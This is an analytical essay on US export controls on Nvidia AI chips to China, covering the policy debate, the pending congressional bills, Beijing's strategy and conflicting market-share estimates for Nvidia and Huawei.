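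McGuire believes the top row describes China's position. Even on assumptions he considers very generous to Huawei, he expected it to produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of Nvidia's output. That is more than twice what Huawei would make, and he estimated that China could not produce as much itself until 2028 or 2029. Split among four large Chinese technology companies, the chips would let each build a data center bigger than any then operating.

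Three million is a high figure, though. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China would probably buy somewhat more than two million chips in a year with no restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The rule that Washington adopted in January 2026 would allow just under a million, according to estimates in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). On McGuire's figures, a million H200s would roughly equal Huawei's output for the year rather than be double it. The Institute for Security and Technology still estimates that this would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make.

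These comparisons show a lot about supply but little about demand, and the argument depends on both. McGuire points out that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, and he blames the difference on China's lack of chips. Chinese companies may also have less money to spend. But Huang himself describes Chinese demand as large, which provides much of the missing evidence. The larger that demand is compared with what Chinese factories can make, the less an Nvidia sale reduces Huawei's sales.

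Huang's better reply is that sales this year affect what Huawei can make later. Even if Chinese chipmakers sold every chip, competition from Nvidia could lower their prices and leave them less to invest. Suppose that without Nvidia they would supply 40 units in the first year, 80 in the second and 120 in the third, for a total of 240. With Nvidia selling 30 units a year, they grow more slowly and supply 40, 65 and 90, for a total of 195. Nvidia has weakened its competitors, as Huang says it would, but China has 285 units, counting Nvidia's 90, which is 45 more than it would have had under a ban.

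Sales would leave China with less computing power over those three years only if they reduced Chinese chipmakers' output by more than 90 units. That reduction could keep growing after the third year, so a longer period would favor Huang. Neither he nor McGuire has estimated how much Huawei's growth depends on the customers that Nvidia lost. Huang is also mainly concerned with Huawei's market share, while McGuire is mainly concerned with China's total computing power.

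### Whether China would have stayed dependent

Supporters also argue that continued sales would not have kept China buying American chips for long, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. If they are right, the controls lost Nvidia customers it was going to lose anyway, and the United States gained time in return.

China's behavior in 2025 supports this view. In September, soon after H20 licences resumed, the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors some chip sales. ITIF concluded that Beijing mainly wanted to support its own chipmakers and that the American ban had been helping them.

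McGuire read the same refusal as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington did offer a better chip, the H200, but Beijing restricted purchases of that too, which counts against his reading. The refusals make it more plausible that China would have sought independence regardless, but they also weaken McGuire's warning about sales, since chips that Beijing keeps out add nothing to China's computing power. Those chips don't keep Chinese developers on CUDA either, which weakens Huang's argument.

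### What to withhold

People who support the controls disagree about how far they should go. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, favors the simplest version: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips". Few of the written statements go that far. Amodei speaks of "powerful" chips, and McGuire defends the limits that applied before December 2025. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, would set the limit lower, since he approves of the April 2025 decision to block the H20. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* also argues against selling the H20, as well as the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China.

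A second group would sell China older chips and withhold the newest. The Trump administration has followed this policy since December 2025, and ITIF defends it on the grounds that the H200's design dates from 2022. But a B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up much of the difference by buying 2.3 times as many H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, therefore want the rules to protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China a generation behind. BIS could limit the number of chips sold by counting the ones it licenses. Conditions on who uses the chips are harder to enforce because, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, the US has little leverage over chips once they are in China.

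Others care more about controlling chipmaking tools, because a lithography machine can produce chips for years, while a chip adds only its own computing power. ITIF (2025) argued in May that working with allies to keep the most advanced tools from China was far more effective than broad bans on chips. Feith wants to restrict both chips and tools, along with the components that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad.

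The last variant concerns chips that never enter China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained in June 2026 that China could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A rented chip gives a Chinese developer the same computing power as one it owns. But the chip's owner or the owner's government can cut off access later, and the developer keeps using CUDA in the meantime, so some people who oppose sales may find renting easier to accept.

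### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to voting on three bills that combine these approaches. Their supporters want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law the policy of selling China only older chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in late April with two other Republicans and three Democrats (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). It would bar sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, though the H200 could still go there. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely (summary from the Office of Senator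 Jim Banks, 2026). Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. If they did not, the United States could restrict their companies' equipment itself. The main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The bill would cover ASML's immersion DUV machines, including spare parts and maintenance for those already in China, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). SMIC relies on DUV machines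 to make Huawei's chips, so the bill could limit Huawei more than any ban on Nvidia. Negotiators have since softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, instead of being banned outright from doing so.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, and ASML says it would speed up China's own toolmakers. Huang makes the same argument about chips, and ASML, like Nvidia, has a financial interest in making it. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. China has so far not managed to replace foreign lithography machines, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. That suggests a ban on tools would hold China back for some time, even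 if it eventually sped up Chinese toolmakers.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that a House committee had already advanced versions of all three bills when senators put them into their draft of the defense bill in July. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). According to Semafor, the White House also still opposed the bills on 27 August, when three conservative groups wrote to House leaders to support them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. Faisal describes his approval as the last one needed, though both houses still had to pass the final text and the president had to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to remove an earlier Banks measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers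 priority over Chinese ones.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government control access to goods over a network. The 2018 law behind the export controls covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods but does not explicitly mention such access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate the next day. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among the legislation to come. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. BIS issued its own rule on overseas data centers in November. The milder Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in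 June with the Republican John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse.

### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

The most basic disagreement is over how much computing power China can produce for itself. Huang gave no source for his figure of "millions" of Huawei chips. McGuire's generous estimate for 2025 was 800,000, and he calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. China's own capacity largely determines whether Nvidia's sales would add to the country's computing power or displace Huawei's chips.

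Huang and McGuire also make opposite predictions about Huawei's exports. Huang expects Huawei to expand abroad from its protected home market. McGuire thinks the shortage in China keeps Huawei's chips there, and that Nvidia's H200 sales to China would free some of them for export. In December 2025, he found no evidence of any large AI data center outside China owned and operated by a Chinese company. Large exports of Ascend chips while China was still short of computing power would be evidence against his view.

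Huang says the controls accelerated China's chip industry, while their supporters say Beijing would have built it anyway and that restrictions on chipmaking tools have slowed it. They also disagree about whether Chinese companies would return to Nvidia if Washington let them, which depends partly on Beijing.

Both sides also need to know how much Nvidia computing power Chinese companies already get by renting chips abroad or buying diverted ones. If they get a lot, the controls have held China back less than their supporters believe, and have driven fewer developers away from CUDA than Huang fears.

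## What Beijing and Chinese technology companies want

Beijing wants an AI industry that the United States cannot cut off. Even if Washington lifted its export controls, Beijing could still keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, as it did with the H20 in 2025. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the model developer DeepSeek want as much computing power as they can get now. Huawei and the smaller Chinese chipmakers want those companies as customers but cannot yet fill all their orders.

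### The government's case for buying weaker chips

A data center runs for years, and its owner has to be able to repair and expand it. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and in July promised to license it again, so a Chinese buyer could not plan even one year ahead. The state newspaper Global Times argued in an editorial on 2 December 2026 that customers in other countries will look for another platform early if they cannot predict how licensing rules will affect expansion and maintenance. The argument applies more strongly to China, the target of the rules.

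*黄仁勋回归英伟达，中国企业更应抓紧自主创新* (Peng, 2026), a comment for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, applies to chips a Chinese saying that what people use develops and what they neglect withers. On this reasoning, a domestic chip can be the better purchase even when it is slower, because buying it helps to make the next one faster. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. Huang accepts much of it, since he objects to China's protected market on the grounds that the protection will work.

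The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued a document on its "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, which Global Times summarizes as a plan to spread AI through the whole economy and society and share the benefits widely. The newspaper measures success by practical results, such as whether factories cut scrap and downtime and whether small companies can afford the systems. Much of that work is inference, often with models of modest size, so a government with these priorities can tolerate slower chips more easily than a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. But this is a flattering account from a newspaper the Communist Party controls, and it fits poorly with the government's protests when Washington restricts the most powerful chips.

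State media have also repeated Huang's claim that the controls backfired. In *Another Chip in the Wall*, a column in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Eric Hovagim (2026) writes that the controls "incubated" the industry Washington wanted to contain, and quotes Huang in support. Hovagim compares chips with electric vehicles, solar panels and batteries, industries in which China caught up and then took the lead. Those industries grew without an American ban on sales to China, so they are better evidence for the effect of Chinese industrial policy than for any effect of export controls.

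Hovagim admits that China still has bottlenecks in EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, and expects a squeeze in the near term. The export controls hurt Chinese companies now, and any benefits would come later. That helps to explain why Beijing condemns the controls even though its own media credit them with building up Chinese chipmakers.

Officials say much less. On 12 November the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that China opposes the "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Six days later a reporter asked another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about Nvidia's decision to stop supplying the H200. *英偉達將不再向中國提供H200芯片？* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報), carries the whole exchange and reports that Guo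 replied only that China had stated its position of principle many times. Neither spokesperson said whether China wanted the chips.

### What the large buyers need

The buyers compete on how good their models are and how soon the next one is ready. Moving code from CUDA to CANN takes engineers' time away from the models. Weaker chips are a problem mainly in training. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, said that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware but that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all" (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). A company can therefore move inference to Chinese chips first and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

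By December the three biggest buyers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were planning a larger shift. They are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). They are doing so because November's US rule on overseas data centers threatened a major source of their computing power.

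*出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), a trade item on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes the same change in general terms, with buyers who used to choose the strongest chip now choosing the one with the steadiest supply. A company can make that choice without caring about national self-reliance. If its managers are responding only to risk, a credible promise of supply might bring some of them back to Nvidia, but it would not sway a government that wants independence for its own sake.

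Model developers are doing the engineering work that the shift requires. DeepSeek has released code for running its models on Ascend chips in live services, and the start-up MiniMax took Ascend and chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, into account when it designed the architecture of its M4 model. *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports both examples and predicts that the shift will strain research in the short term. Designing a model around a chip avoids some later porting but ties the model more closely to that chip.

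Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the bank Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope with this best because they invested early in data centers and hardware in China (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Start-ups such as MiniMax and Moonshot AI would have to rent from these larger rivals. Alibaba has mixed interests, since it buys Nvidia's chips and also designs competing ones.

Switching away from Nvidia's software may also be getting easier. Peng cites the unnamed head of a Chinese model company as saying that CUDA's advantage is crumbling quickly because developers can use AI to build equivalent software. If that is right, Huang's argument is weaker, because sales would do less to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform and a ban would do less to keep them on Huawei's. For now, many still depend on Nvidia. Isabel Hilton (2026), in *Jensen Huang: the view from China*,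 an article in the British magazine Prospect, writes that a reported 1.5 million Chinese developers have signed up to Nvidia's software, and that November's scandal over Huang made people in China fear losing access to it.

### What the chipmakers gain

Chinese chipmakers benefit whenever Washington or Beijing turns a customer away from Nvidia. *英伟达黄仁勋「绝密讲话」泄露* (Zhong, 2026), published on a Chinese hardware site, reports second-hand that senior Huawei executive Eric Xu "thanked" the United States in June because its sanctions had made China's chip supply chain grow up. The remark fits Huawei's commercial position. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, was more careful when asked how its technology compared with its rivals'. "We have found pretty good solutions," she said, adding that only time would tell who could move faster (ABC News).

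But Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers cannot yet replace Nvidia. SMIC's factories are almost full, and some customers face long waits. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether.

Even while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, protection lets it charge more and win customers who, having ported their software to its chips, are more likely to order the next Ascend. Tao and Chi report that in September Huawei moved CANN to community-driven open-source development, which lets outside programmers help fill its gaps.

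### How the government divides the market

Chinese technology companies want to import Nvidia's chips until Chinese ones are good enough and plentiful enough. Chinese chipmakers need customers before their chips are good enough, because the chips improve through customers' use. A complete import ban would leave the technology companies short of computing power, while unrestricted imports would let them put off the move to Huawei's Ascend chips year after year.

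Beijing has demanded the most from the organizations it can control most easily. According to Hovagim, a government directive steers state-funded data centers toward domestic chips. These data centers give Huawei guaranteed orders, and the state bears much of the cost of using weaker hardware. Private companies have had more freedom, though Beijing has also urged them to buy Chinese chips and has restricted their H200 purchases.

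Another reported measure requires private companies to buy a certain proportion of domestic chips, mainly Ascends, with each purchase from Nvidia, according to 红茶 (2026), *黄仁勋哀叹：英伟达中国市场营收占比仅剩9%*, a post on a Chinese gaming site. Such a rule would help reconcile the companies' interests with Beijing's, since buyers would get Nvidia chips and Huawei's orders would grow with those purchases. But the post gives no ratio and names no regulation. It also repeats a report that no Chinese company had yet bought an H200, so the rule, if it exists, may have applied to few purchases.

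Renting computing power abroad relieved some of the pressure. Wang estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Those companies could train on Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, for example, while data centers in China filled up with Huawei's Ascend chips, and neither Huawei nor the buyers lost much. Whether or not Beijing planned it, the arrangement let the government restrict imports without depriving its leading AI companies of computing power. The American rule of November threatens to end the arrangement, which is why Tencent and Alibaba warned investors of disruption that month.

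Hilton finds that China's policy on advanced chips is as contradictory as America's, and that large technology companies in both countries depart from stated policy in practice. Much of the contradiction in China's policy disappears if Beijing is trying to limit Nvidia's market share without giving up Nvidia's chips entirely.

### Chinese reactions to Huang

Chinese commentators tend to agree with Huang about the effects of the controls but reject his proposed response. Peng tells Chinese readers that Huang defended sales to China by arguing to American regulators and investors that Nvidia's dominance would make it harder for China to develop its own advanced chips. The trade item on ifeng cites Huang's warning about DeepSeek releasing a model first on Huawei's chips, but presents DeepSeek's move to Ascend as progress.

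Huang's departure from Nvidia gave these commentators another argument. He resigned on 12 November after admitting to an extramarital affair. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence believed Chinese state security had recruited Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips, and that she had targeted him. Beijing denies the allegation, and *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (Cole, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified it. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened.

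State media treated the resignation as a sign that politics had taken over American technology. Experts quoted by Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, predicted that Washington might tighten its controls, which could prompt more Chinese innovation. Others saw a commercial opening, and Chen and Yin (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period*, report a comparison with China's Warring States period, in which some chipmakers would join more customers' supply chains.

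The public welcomed Huang back more warmly than the state press did. His return was among the top topics on the social network Weibo, and the investor Duan Yongping wrote, "I'm very happy that Jensen is coming back," according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Chinese shares nevertheless rose less than others in the global rally that followed. Within hours, Global Times' *Jensen Huang’s dramatic reinstatement* (2026) warned of further "witch hunts" in the form of congressional hearings and delayed export licences. Cole describes a later commentary in which the newspaper concluded that each American restriction leaves China no choice but to build its own complete chip supply chain.

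People in the industry expected little practical benefit. In *A Chinese Tech Reporter's Shrug Over the Jensen Huang Saga* (Wang, 2026), Chen Du, a Chinese technology journalist, described a consensus that Nvidia's shipments to China would tighten no matter who ran Nvidia, because the company had to manage political pressure at home. Peng advised Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to stay open to working with Nvidia but not to slow their own innovation.

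### Whether China still needs Nvidia's chips

Beijing's coolness toward Nvidia could mean China no longer needs the company's chips. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". In March, an analyst quoted in Global Times said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional". In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of licensed H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

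The most striking evidence that Beijing is not just posturing is its refusal to let in a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, which Reuters reported in November. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the shipment equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies could have access to about one million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. If that is 30% of their total computing power, as Wang estimates, the total is about 3.3 million, and the chips in Hong Kong would raise it by nearly a fifth.

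Chinese companies still appear to want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, before it stopped. Those sales are evidence of demand, whether or not Beijing then let customers install the chips. Hovagim concedes in a state magazine that gray-market trading shows continuing demand for Nvidia's chips, and Rui Ma, who founded the research company Tech Buzz China, says demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply. The three companies now moving their budgets are doing so because Washington threatened their access to Nvidia's chips, not because they had stopped wanting them.

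The government also tried to keep that access. On 17 November, a day after Washington announced its limits on overseas data centers, the Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States went ahead (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Chinese ministries object to most American controls, so the protest alone is weak evidence of how much Beijing values the access. But China could back the threat by resuming its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban after Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, and later suspended it as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November and the truce on 10 January (The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026)). Sun Chenghao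 of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that what matters to Beijing is "whether Washington changes the restrictions themselves".

Beijing's attitude is probably partly a bargaining tactic, as McGuire argued, but that does not easily explain why it also held back the H200, unless it was waiting for Blackwell. The minerals ban is also weaker evidence than it looks, because China imposed it in response to American controls that covered chipmaking tools and memory, which China may need more than finished Nvidia chips.

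The record fits Beijing rationing Nvidia's chips better than it fits indifference or a bluff. Beijing seems to want enough Nvidia computing power to keep its AI companies competitive, preferably in data centers abroad, but not so much at home that they stop buying from Huawei. If so, the amount it accepts should fall as Chinese chipmakers produce more, and rise if American limits on renting computing power leave its companies badly short of it.

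## How much of the market Nvidia has lost, and to whom

In October 2025 Huang told an interviewer from the trading firm Citadel Securities that Nvidia was "100% out of China". "We went from 95% market share to 0%," he said, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. A year later the market research firm IDC still ranked Nvidia first in China, with 34% of the AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026. Huang and IDC were counting different things, and neither counted the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

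### Huang's 95% and his zero

Nvidia's accounts roughly support Huang's figure of zero for the months in which he first used it. According to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company sold about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips two quarters earlier.

Huang later repeated the claim to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, saying that in China "we have now dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* points out that he was talking only about Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers.

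Those sales did not stay at zero. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation, told investors that it had no current plans to ship more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The zero figure was therefore about right in late 2025, wrong for part of 2026, and right again from November.

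Even the $2.4 billion may leave out a lot. If it covered all the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have charged about $4,000 each for chips that normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia either had not yet sold most of those chips or recorded the sales outside China.

The 95% is harder to check because it is Huang's own figure for the time before the export controls, 2022 or earlier. The brokerage Bernstein puts Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024. If both are right, Nvidia lost nearly 30 percentage points while it could still legally sell weakened chips in China, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. But Huang and Bernstein may have counted different products, so the early fall could have been smaller.

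### What the research firms estimate

IDC's reports are for paying clients, but Reuters has seen two of them. The first covers 2025, when Nvidia, its American rival AMD and the Chinese chipmakers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of them, or 55%, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Khaleej Times.

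The second report covers January to June 2026, when Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and held 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 and reached 28% (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)).

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research also gave Kok and colleagues a figure of 55% for 2025. It matches IDC's exactly, so it may well be IDC's number and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

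Bernstein's estimates of Nvidia's share have varied. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported Bernstein's estimates as about 54% for 2025 and 8% for 2026. In June 2026, ABC News reported the same 8% but gave Bernstein's 2025 estimate as about 40%, level with Huawei. The 14-point difference for the same year suggests how uncertain all these shares are.

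| Who estimates | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | about 95% | not given |
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% | not given |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% |
| Bernstein, as reported in December 2025 | 2025 | 54% | not given |
| Bernstein, as reported in June 2026 | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| Huang | October 2025 | 0% | not given |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
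| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | 8% | about 50% |

All the estimates except Huang's show that Nvidia's share of the market fell steeply over two years but not to zero. They differ on whether Nvidia is now a minor seller in China or still the largest.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Timing explains part of the gap. A market share figure for all of 2025 includes the H20s that Nvidia sold before April, while Huang was describing the market in October.

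But timing can't explain IDC's numbers. If 678,000 chips was a 44% fall, Nvidia must have shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. That leaves about a million of the year's 2.2 million for the second half, when Nvidia was selling hardly any H20s. The 678,000 figure for early 2026 is also hard to explain, since Nvidia said in May that it had earned nothing from its H200 licences.

IDC therefore seems to be counting Nvidia chips other than the H20 and H200. Some could be weaker cards that need no licence, or chips that distributors and server makers already had in stock. Others could have entered China illegally. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026), an item on the Chinese news site ifeng, notes that IDC did not specify which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, Blackwell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If they do, some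 of Nvidia's apparent share consists of diverted chips, and Huang could be right about his company's sales even though Chinese buyers kept installing its products.

IDC also counts every chip as one unit, so an H200 adds as much to Nvidia's share as an H20, even though the H200 does nearly seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Shares measured by revenue can be very different. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only sellers and each sold 100 chips, Nvidia at $25,000 apiece and Huawei at $10,000, each would have half the market by units, but Nvidia would have 71% by revenue.

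Some research firms count only the more powerful chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" AI accelerators for cloud data centers in 2026, 136% more than the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards of all kinds, so DIGITIMES leaves out nearly half the cards IDC counted. TrendForce (2026) also counts only high-end chips in its forecast that Chinese products will take nearly 90% of the market in 2026.

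Bernstein's 8% must have a different basis from IDC's figures too. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026. Even if it shipped none in the second half, the year's total would have to reach about 8.5 million, more than twice the 2025 market, for these to be 8% of it. TMTPost reported Bernstein's forecast on 5 December 2025, days before President Trump agreed to license the H200, so Bernstein could not have allowed for those sales.

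Nvidia's own accounts are the best guide to what it sells in China with American permission, which is very little. IDC's count is a better guide to the hardware that Chinese data centers are installing, though it is vague about where the Nvidia chips come from. The 8% figure is a forecast, but Huang's critics and supporters have both quoted it as a measurement.

### Zero sales and a large share of the computing power

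Market share covers the chips that buyers acquire in a given period. Chinese developers also use chips their companies bought years ago and chips in other countries that they access remotely. Nvidia's chips can therefore provide much of the computing power that Chinese companies use even when Nvidia has no current sales in China.

Suppose Chinese companies have 1,000 units of computing power in total. If about 30% of it is overseas, as Wang estimates, then 300 units are in foreign data centers, and Nvidia's chips provide 270 of those. The other 700 are in China. During the year, the companies add 200 of those 700, all with chips from Chinese chipmakers.

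Nvidia's share of the year's sales in China is 0 out of 200, which is the zero Huang describes. Its share of the computing power that Chinese companies use is 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. If every chip they use abroad were Nvidia's, that share would be 30%.

Even 30% is too low, because it assumes no Nvidia chips remain in China. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million there in 2025 alone, and data centers keep such chips running for years. If older Nvidia chips and any diverted ones supply 300 of the 700 units in China, Nvidia's share of the computing power in use rises to 57%. Only the 30% comes from an actual estimate. The other quantities are illustrative, and Nvidia's true share could be well above or below 57%.

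This matters for Huang's argument about developers, because they can keep using CUDA after Nvidia stops selling chips. In the example, if Chinese chipmakers add another 200 units the next year and nobody retires any Nvidia chips, Nvidia's share falls from 57% to 47.5%. Developers would move away from Nvidia over several years, or much faster if the American rule of November 2026 cuts off access to the chips abroad.

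Nvidia's position probably also varies by type of work. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of their home market while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models. A company that uses Nvidia for training still needs people who know CUDA, even if most of the chips it buys are Ascends.

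### Who gained

Huang usually names Huawei as the winner. The ifeng item, published on 13 October 2026, paraphrases him as saying that American policy forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. IDC's figures only partly support this.

The table's 2025 shares are each company's shipments divided by the total of about 4 million chips. IDC put Hygon at 5% of Chinese companies' shipments, which comes to about 80,000 chips. The last row is the remainder.

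| Chipmaker | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in first half of 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 34% | −21 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% | +8 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 4% | +1 |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Others, including AMD | about 420,000 | 10% | 19% | +9 |

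Nvidia lost 21 percentage points of market share, and Huawei gained 8 of them, or less than two-fifths. The group at the bottom gained slightly more than Huawei. In 2025 that group consisted of AMD, with 4% of the market, and small Chinese companies such as the start-ups MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. It is not clear which of them did best in 2026, but nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, according to TechNode.

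The comparison is between a half-year and a full year. Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 avoids that mismatch. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so its shipments grew by at most about 270,000, roughly half of what Nvidia lost.

Forecasters expected Huawei to have a larger share. Bernstein predicted that it would have about half the Chinese market in 2026, and Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* put its share at 60% by the end of the year. If the market stays at about 2 million chips in the second half, as in the first, Huawei would need to ship about 1.4 million chips in those six months to have half of the year's total by IDC's count. That is two and a half times as many as it shipped in the first half. The forecasts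 are easier to believe if they refer to revenue, or to high-end chips alone.

The order behind Huawei is also less settled than some coverage suggests. IDC ranks T-Head ahead of Cambricon in both periods, but in June *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) named Huawei and Cambricon as the companies set to dominate the market for AI servers.

Unlike the others, T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to two of Nvidia's large customers, Alibaba and Baidu. When Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own data center, Nvidia loses a sale. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, even though they are free to buy Nvidia's, so Nvidia would probably have lost some of Alibaba's and Baidu's orders even without export controls, and would find them hard to win back.

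Smaller companies appear open to several suppliers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Nvidia remained popular, but many respondents were evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon. The sample is small, but it covers ordinary corporate buyers, who get less attention than Tencent and ByteDance.

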